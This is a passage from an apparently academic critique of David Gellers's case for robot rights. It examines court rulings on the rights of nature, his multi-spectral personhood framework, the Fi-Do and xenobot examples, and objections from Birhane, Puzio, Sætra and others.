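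This second answer gives the intuitive result, but the ecological theory no longer decides the case. The answer separates the robot dog from the toaster because people respond to the dog as they would to an animal, which is the human-centred tendency that the ethic was supposed to overcome. It also favours charming machines over useful ones. Hardly anybody will mourn a pump that keeps a wetland from drying out, though the pump matters far more to its ecosystem than a robot dog does.

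### What court rulings can show

Gellers also draws on the work of judges, some of whom have applied similar ideas. In 2017 Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona, a judge of Colombia's Supreme Court, granted habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention, to a spectacled bear named Chucho. The regional environmental authority had moved the bear from a nature reserve to a zoo in Barranquilla. Tolosa blamed Enlightenment thinkers for encouraging the exploitation of nature, cited Leopold and Naess, and ordered the bear's return within 30 days. Gellers borrows the phrase "ecocentric-anthropic" from this ruling. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling the following month. In early 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two, and its president said that Colombian law did not recognize an animal's right to freedom.

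Also in 2017, the High Court of Uttarakhand, India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons. It reasoned that the rivers are sacred to Hindus, that communities depend on them, and that the law may create new persons when society needs them. The judges added that even "objects or things" could qualify, which is why Gellers finds the Indian cases the most promising for machines. He reports in an endnote that India's Supreme Court "overturned" the decision, agreeing with the state government that it was "legally unsustainable". By other accounts, the court only stayed the decision, suspending it until a full hearing. Gellers returns to the bear and the rivers in his final chapter but does not mention what happened on appeal.

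Other rulings in the book also upheld rights of nature, and Gellers reports no reversals. An Ecuadorian court protected the Vilcabamba river from road-building debris in 2011, and Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised nature as a subject of rights in a case about the polluted Atrato River. But he acknowledges that none of his four rights-of-nature cases extended "nature" to built things, and that every complaint began with alleged harm to people.

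The reversals do not prove that Tolosa was wrong about the bear, because courts have no special authority on moral status. Gellers points out that they once treated enslaved people as property, and he also holds that the law can make almost anything a person if this serves a social purpose. A ruling can show that an idea is workable, for example that someone can speak for a river in court and obtain a remedy. *New Article on Nature and the Law* describes later work in which Gellers sorts such legal arrangements by their form, who represents nature and the worldview behind them. The classification helps a legislator who has already decided to protect something, but it does not settle whether the thing can be wronged.

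A judge's reasons can be good moral arguments even if the ruling is overturned on appeal. Tolosa's reasons included the fact that animals are sentient, which supports the properties approach. The Uttarakhand court appealed to people's religious and practical needs, which give the rivers value *for* somebody. Neither argument gives much support to the moral status of a robot that cannot feel and that no one holds sacred.

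### Robot rights and harm to people

In a 2020 paper, Birhane and van Dijk objected to the whole debate over robot rights. They argued that it is a preoccupation of the privileged and distracts from the harm that biased systems, exploited labour and lost privacy do to people with the least power. They wanted ethicists to discuss human welfare and the responsibility of those who design, sell and deploy the machines.

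Gellers replies that their title attacks a straw man, since people do not promote robot rights solely as a means to human welfare. He also calls the choice they offer a false dichotomy, because a society can protect both robots and people. He is right as a matter of logic. Campaigners for animals have often been told to help humans first, and that complaint has never shown that animals do not matter. But attention is limited, and the moral claims of robots are speculative, unlike those of underpaid data workers. Gellers does not really address this worry about priorities.

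In 2024 Birhane and van Dijk wrote a longer critique with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. They still held that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights, but they added a legal argument. They wrote that robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which have increased the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They argued that rights for machines could protect the AI industry from legal accountability while its products extend surveillance and damage the environment.

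This is a stronger objection, and Gellers could not have anticipated it in his 2021 reply. His book supplies some evidence for it, since he lists shielding humans from liability among the practical benefits of treating companies and ships as persons. The comparison with rivers strengthens the objection, because the people who live along a river with rights are natural candidates to speak for it, whereas the natural candidate to speak for a commercial robot is the company that made it.

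The objection concerns legal rights, though, and leaves open whether a robot could have moral status without them. Gellers can also answer part of it with his own ethic, which holds that an act is right only when it tends to bring inclusion and compassion to all. By that standard, a legal right that helped a company escape responsibility for injuring people would be wrong. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale could accept that conclusion but would probably ask why he needs robots in the moral circle to reach it.

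### The exchange with Puzio

Critics like these think Gellers has gone too far in bringing machines into ethics. Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente, also disagrees with him but largely shares his aims. In *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), she argues that robot ethics still takes its basic concepts from human beings. This is obvious when philosophers require consciousness for moral status, but she finds it in Coeckelbergh and Gunkel too. She calls their relational approach "modest" because, as she reads them, a robot matters when it appears *as if* it had human properties.

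Puzio proposes to start earlier, with concepts such as autonomy, agency and responsibility. Philosophers usually treat these as things an individual has and then ask whether a robot has them too. She argues that they depend on bodies, contexts and actions in which animals and machines already take part, so some actions are hybrids of human and machine. She calls this approach "eco-relational", with "eco" taken from the Greek word for house, because "environment" suggests that everything else merely surrounds human beings. She also draws on African thought about a "web of life", in which a river can deserve moral consideration because other beings need it to live.

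In *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers (2024) credits her with improving our understanding of how morally significant properties work in experience. He objects that she misrepresents earlier relational work, neglects the importance of machines to the larger environment, and concentrates on ethical concepts when she should begin from an ethical system.

Gellers's complaint about Puzio's treatment of earlier work is partly justified. Gunkel rejects the properties approach outright, and "as if" describes Coeckelbergh better than Gunkel. Puzio also writes that robot ethics has largely neglected environmental ethics and non-Western thought about nonhumans, although Gellers had published a book three years earlier that draws on both. Gellers's demand for a system is less convincing. If Puzio is right that robots already take part in human agency, that is true under any ethical system, and Gellers's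 own six tenets have not yet led to a clear verdict on the toaster.

Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, answered Gellers's criticisms of her method and its consequences, and maintained that taking relations with animals and technology seriously disrupts traditional ethical concepts. Her title also raises a difficulty for Gellers. Most machines matter to the larger environment because of the metal and energy they consume and the waste they leave. Someone who judged them by their environmental effects might conclude that people should build fewer of them.

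## How Gellers combines relations with properties

The critical environmental ethic admits artefacts to the moral circle but provides no way to distinguish a robot dog from a toaster. In the last chapter of *Rights for Robots*, Gellers pairs it with a "multi-spectral framework" for working out which kinds of personhood a particular thing might have. In the book, he counts a machine's features as they appear to whoever deals with it. In the xenobot paper, he and Hoły-Łuczaj combine relations with properties differently, by counting what the machine can actually do, whether or not anyone has noticed.

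### The multi-spectral framework

The framework has six criteria, each tied to one of Gellers's four kinds of personhood:

| Criterion | What it covers | Personhood |
|---|---|---|
| Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience | Psychological |
| Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will | Moral |
| Capacity | Ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements | Legal |
| Utility | Practical reasons for making the thing a legal person | Legal |
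| Contextuality | Its place in society and in an ecosystem, and the relations within its assemblage | Relational |
| Physicality | What it is made of and how it looks to those who meet it | Relational |

Gellers takes the idea of a spectrum from Chris Fowler, an archaeologist who writes about dimensions of personhood. Every criterion comes in degrees, and its importance varies with the situation. Gellers calls his tools "menus, not quadratic equations". No criterion has a minimum score, so a robot that scores zero on mentality is still a candidate for moral status.

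Relational personhood usually comes first. Someone meets a robot and forms an impression of it, and that encounter affects the robot's chances of moral personhood. If the robot qualifies, the next question is whether it is an agent or a patient. A robot with some responsibility of its own, separate from that of its programmers and users, may be an agent, and any other is probably a patient. This is hard to reconcile with Gellers's definitions, because they tie moral personhood to accountability and a patient need not be accountable for anything. "Moral personhood" here has to mean something closer to being morally considerable.

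Gellers borrows from Coeckelbergh the rule that properties count only as they appear to someone within a relation. He widens the "us" in "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" to "whomever or whatever" is present, which could include bears, idols and other robots. It is much harder to say how a robot appears to an idol than how it appears to a bear, and the observers in both of Gellers's worked examples are human.

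Other philosophers had already used both properties and relations. Mary Anne Warren, in a 1997 book, combined principles based on life, sentience and moral agency with others based on membership in social and ecological communities. Gellers objects that she ranks properties above relations, that her approach still requires guesswork about which traits a thing has, and that it keeps the old boundary between artefacts and everything else. Søraker, in *The moral status of information and information technologies*, calls his theory relational and draws on both Western and East Asian philosophy. But he defines moral status as a claim to have one's well-being considered, so a thing must still have a property, well-being, before it can have moral status.

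Unlike Warren, Gellers does not rank properties and relations, so his approach gives less guidance when they conflict. Warren can put a stray dog that nobody loves ahead of a robot dog that somebody loves, because the stray can suffer, while Gellers can only say that it depends on the context.

### Fi-Do and the stolen charger

Gellers tests the framework on an invented case. An elderly woman who lives alone buys a robot dog and names it Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts but hears well. She talks to Fi-Do all day, and it cheers her up by barking back and settling beside her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar takes her valuables, including Fi-Do's charging station. Fi-Do runs down and she cannot revive it. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and, if so, whether the burglar violated them.

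Gellers thinks sentience is too simple a test for the moral status of Fi-Do, a robot dog that would fail it because it feels nothing. He has some evidence that people see robot dogs as more than gadgets. Melson and colleagues analysed three studies and found that people treat the robots as artefacts with some attributes of living animals, including mental states and moral standing. The roboticist Atsuo Takanishi told Gellers that his mother often talked to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, as though it were a baby or a pet.

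Gellers's analysis relies mostly on contextuality. The woman has named Fi-Do and feels close to it, her society might attach spiritual value to dogs and to technology, and Fi-Do depends on others for power. As for mentality, she hears Fi-Do yelp when it bumps into a wall, so it may seem to her to have feelings more than intentions. Gellers doesn't discuss physicality separately, though a body that can cosy up to its owner presumably helps. Autonomy contributes little, because nobody would hold Fi-Do responsible for anything, which makes it a patient at most.

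The other two criteria, capacity and utility, concern the law. Gellers says someone would have to assess Fi-Do's capacity but doesn't say what it is. Under utility, he suggests that making Fi-Do a legal person might deter burglars from robbing elderly people of their robot companions, or encourage people to treat animals and robots more humanely.

Gellers reaches no verdict, and ends by saying that legislators or judges could spell out whatever rights Fi-Do has. Most of the considerations he lists are about the woman, who has lost a companion and a piece of property. To see what anyone owes Fi-Do itself, we can suppose instead that she buys a newer model and leaves Fi-Do uncharged in a cupboard. The relation has ended, so Fi-Do's standing presumably falls just when nobody is left to look after it, whereas a real dog that has been abandoned has at least as strong a claim on people as one that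 is loved.

It is also unclear whose impression counts. Gellers starts from the owner's, but the burglar was the one who acted, and he may have thought the charger was an ordinary piece of electronics. Gellers accepts that observers will care about different qualities but doesn't say whose view prevails when they disagree. And since the woman judges Fi-Do largely by sound, a successful cataract operation could lower its standing without changing Fi-Do at all.

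Gellers does reach a verdict in his second example, about a humanoid sex robot called Pat. Pat's owner loves it but, out of self-pity, hits it across the face on the subway, horrifying the other passengers. Gellers calls the owner's conduct "unequivocally unjust and, therefore, unethical", and says that this would influence the assessment of Pat's personhood. But the point of assessing Pat's personhood was to find out whether hitting Pat could wrong it. If the injustice of the blow already counts as evidence, the argument is circular. Gellers also mentions strengthening norms against domestic violence, which is a good reason to object to the blow but doesn't mean that Pat was wronged.

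### What a xenobot can do

The xenobot paper concerns a machine that hardly anyone will grow fond of. Xenobots are less than a millimetre across. An evolutionary algorithm tests body designs on a computer, and researchers build the best ones from the embryonic cells of an African clawed frog. Xenobots can move through water, heal after damage and behave as a group. They can also replicate by sweeping loose cells together into new xenobots, although a researcher quoted in Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* says that nobody will ever see this happen in the wild. Bioethics Today's *Living robots* says that they live for about a week and are not robots or machines in any traditional sense, since they consist entirely of cells.

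In the conference draft of their paper, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj choose the xenobot as a "most likely" case, one that even a strict environmental philosopher might admit to the moral circle. They first consider that xenobots might one day clean up pollution or deliver drugs, which could give them a moral claim through their role in an ecosystem or in human life. But xenobots cannot do these things yet, so Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj set the argument aside. This is a sensible concession that many writers on future machines do not make.

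Their main argument uses Benjamin Hale's three questions:

1. Is the xenobot morally considerable? Yes, because it is a concrete individual in the physical environment and someone could damage or destroy it. The criterion is simply "being in existence".
2. What must people take into account about it? All its traits, including its capacities for self-repair, movement and replication.
3. How much weight do these considerations carry? The draft leaves this outside its scope.

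They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from exercising its capacities unless there is a justification. Nobody has to decide first whether it is alive, because it can qualify on the grounds usually reserved for lifeless things and then receive consideration for what it does.

The draft's subtitle referred to the "moral considerability" of intelligent machines. The published paper changed this to "moral status" but kept the older phrase as a keyword. The change matters because, on Hale's scheme, moral status depends on the answers to all three questions, and the draft answers only two.

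This second combination has an advantage over the book's. Gellers rejected consciousness as a test partly because nobody can detect it in a machine, but anyone with a microscope can watch a xenobot move or heal. It is less clear why these capacities should matter morally. A self-sealing tyre repairs its own punctures, but this gives nobody a reason to hesitate before scrapping it. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj say that the xenobot's vital activities are critical to its identity and therefore matter more than any single property such as sentience. But even if an activity makes a thing what it is, it does not follow that losing the activity is bad *for* the thing.

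Bacteria also move, repair themselves and replicate, so washing one's hands would need a justification too. Handwashing is obviously justified, but only because human health outweighs whatever claim the bacteria have, and the draft sets aside the question of how much such claims weigh. If a researcher throws out a dish of healthy xenobots to make room for the next experiment, whether that reason is good enough depends entirely on how much the xenobots matter.

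### Software without a body

Much of the AI people now deal with has no body of its own, and Gellers's two combinations treat it very differently. In the book, physicality is one of six criteria and has no minimum, so lacking a body is at most a disadvantage. Gellers also starts from the roboticist Alan Winfield's broad definition of robots, which he reads as covering a phone that runs an AI assistant. A chatbot that someone confides in every evening could do well on contextuality and, to that person, on mentality, and it might do better than Fi-Do.

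The xenobot paper suggests the opposite. In 2019 Hoły-Łuczaj argued that artefacts are morally considerable because humans can affect them, and that they have an interest in continuing to exist as physical individuals. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj explain in their xenobot draft that this argument excludes digital artefacts, because nobody can damage them physically. The draft doesn't explicitly exclude AI, but it counts the xenobot as morally considerable on the same grounds, as a concrete individual that someone can damage.

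If only physical individuals can qualify, a program would fail the first question whatever its capacities, and nobody would ask the second. Oddly, even a program that could suffer would be excluded, while a paperclip would qualify. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj could reply that software always runs on hardware that someone can smash. But a company can run the same model on thousands of chips and move it between them, so smashing one chip does the model little harm, and it is hard to say which physical individual the model is.

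Gellers probably doesn't want to exclude software. In his 2024 reply to Puzio, he called for an ethic that takes in "technological entities like forms of artificial intelligence". He could include them by dropping the physical requirement and using the second question to decide which entities qualify. Software would then need some capacity worth considering, and whether it has one would be a further dispute. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites Moosavi's argument that machine learning does not bring AI any closer to having a good of its own.

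The book's approach is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it is unclear whether the user has a relation with the model, the character it plays or a single long conversation. Gellers never had to decide this because Fi-Do is one object with one owner.

### Sætra's objections and a cherished pencil

In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021), of Østfold University College in Norway, raises three objections to the relational approach of four writers, including Gellers. He argues that it fails to escape the human-centredness its proponents criticise in others, but he doesn't claim the approach is wrong overall.

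Sætra's first objection is that relational views put humans back at the centre. An ethic can do this by holding that only humans matter, or by holding that other things matter because humans value them. He thinks relational views avoid the first but do the second, because whether a robot counts depends on how humans perceive it. He adds that a real relationship has two sides, but on these views what goes on inside the robot seems to be irrelevant.

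Gellers can answer that the observers in his framework need not be human, but this helps little when the only perceptions he describes are those of Fi-Do's owner, Pat's owner and some subway passengers. The xenobot paper contains a better answer, since a xenobot would exist and repair itself whether or not anyone cared. Sætra also says that human-centredness is not necessarily a fault, but Gellers cannot use this defence because rejecting human-centredness is a tenet of his ethic.

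The second objection is that relational views are really properties views, because what a thing is like shapes how people relate to it. Sætra's example is Paro, a robotic seal. If moral status depends on an actual bond, someone who has grown fond of one Paro owes something to that one but nothing to an identical Paro in the next room. If it depends on the potential for bonds, every Paro counts, but that potential is a property.

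Gellers concedes in his book that even an "explicitly relational" approach must incorporate perceived characteristics. Sætra acknowledges this but says that it brings back some of the old problems with properties. His criticism is only partly right about the book, because it is much easier to establish how a robot appears than whether it is conscious. The criticism does hold for the xenobot paper, where actual capacities determine what people must consider, although Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj choose capacities that are easy to observe. The concession also makes it harder to present the relational approach as fully separate from one based on properties. In online forum comments, Gellers called the approach based on mental properties "a dead end" and the relational one "more realistic, accurate, and less controversial".

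Sætra's third objection to relying on relations is that people see human traits in all sorts of things, such as a child's security blanket or the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*. If a felt relation is enough for moral standing, these objects have it; otherwise, someone has to decide which relations count, and by what criteria. Müller (2021) likewise finds in *Is it time for robot rights?* that the relational turn has "highly problematic consequences". For example, snapping a cherished pencil that its owner has written with for thirty years would be unkind to the owner, but it is hard to believe that it would wrong the pencil.

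Under the book's framework, the pencil does badly on mentality and autonomy but well on contextuality, and it remains a candidate because there is no minimum to meet. Gellers could call its claim very slight, like the toaster's, but to explain why Fi-Do's claim is stronger, he would have to cite a fact about Fi-Do itself, that it barks back.

The xenobot paper handles the pencil better. The pencil is morally considerable because it exists, whether or not anyone cherishes it, but it has no capacities to protect. Hale's distinction between whether a thing is morally considerable and what people must consider about it therefore lets Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj count nearly everything as considerable without owing much to most of it. The argument is still somewhat awkward because it also gives some importance to a thing's physical integrity, which people compromise whenever they sharpen a pencil.

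### Deciding without weights or thresholds

People often make good decisions without a formula. Family courts in many countries, for example, decide where a child should live by considering the child's wishes, each parent's circumstances and much else, with no fixed weights. In *Karnail Singh*, an Indian High Court gave rights to the entire animal kingdom. Gellers says his framework can work in a similar way, by drawing on properties, relations, law, social need and religious doctrine.

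But the family court has one aim, the welfare of the child, so the judge knows why each factor matters. Gellers's criteria have no single aim. Utility concerns what would benefit society, while mentality concerns what a robot seems to be like, and a high score on one is no evidence of a high score on the other. The three values of his ethic are meant to settle which rights a robot should have, but they can conflict too. Gellers describes the reasoning in the rights-of-nature cases as "reactive, eclectic, and context-specific, hardly a portable recipe", a description that could also apply to his own framework.

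Gellers's approach also brings back thresholds. He says that a robot may become a legal person if it has "sufficient" capacity or utility for its context, and he speaks of robots "qualifying" for moral personhood. Both words imply a cutoff, even if it varies with the context, and he gives no method for finding it.

The framework can still support some comparisons. If one machine does at least as well as another on every criterion, and better on some, it has the stronger case however the criteria are weighted. Fi-Do probably beats the toaster in this way. It doesn't beat the wetland pump, which does better on ecology but seems less like a creature with a mind. Without weights, the framework can't rank those two. Even where the comparison works, it shows only that Fi-Do's case is stronger than the toaster's, which would still be true if neither had any moral status.
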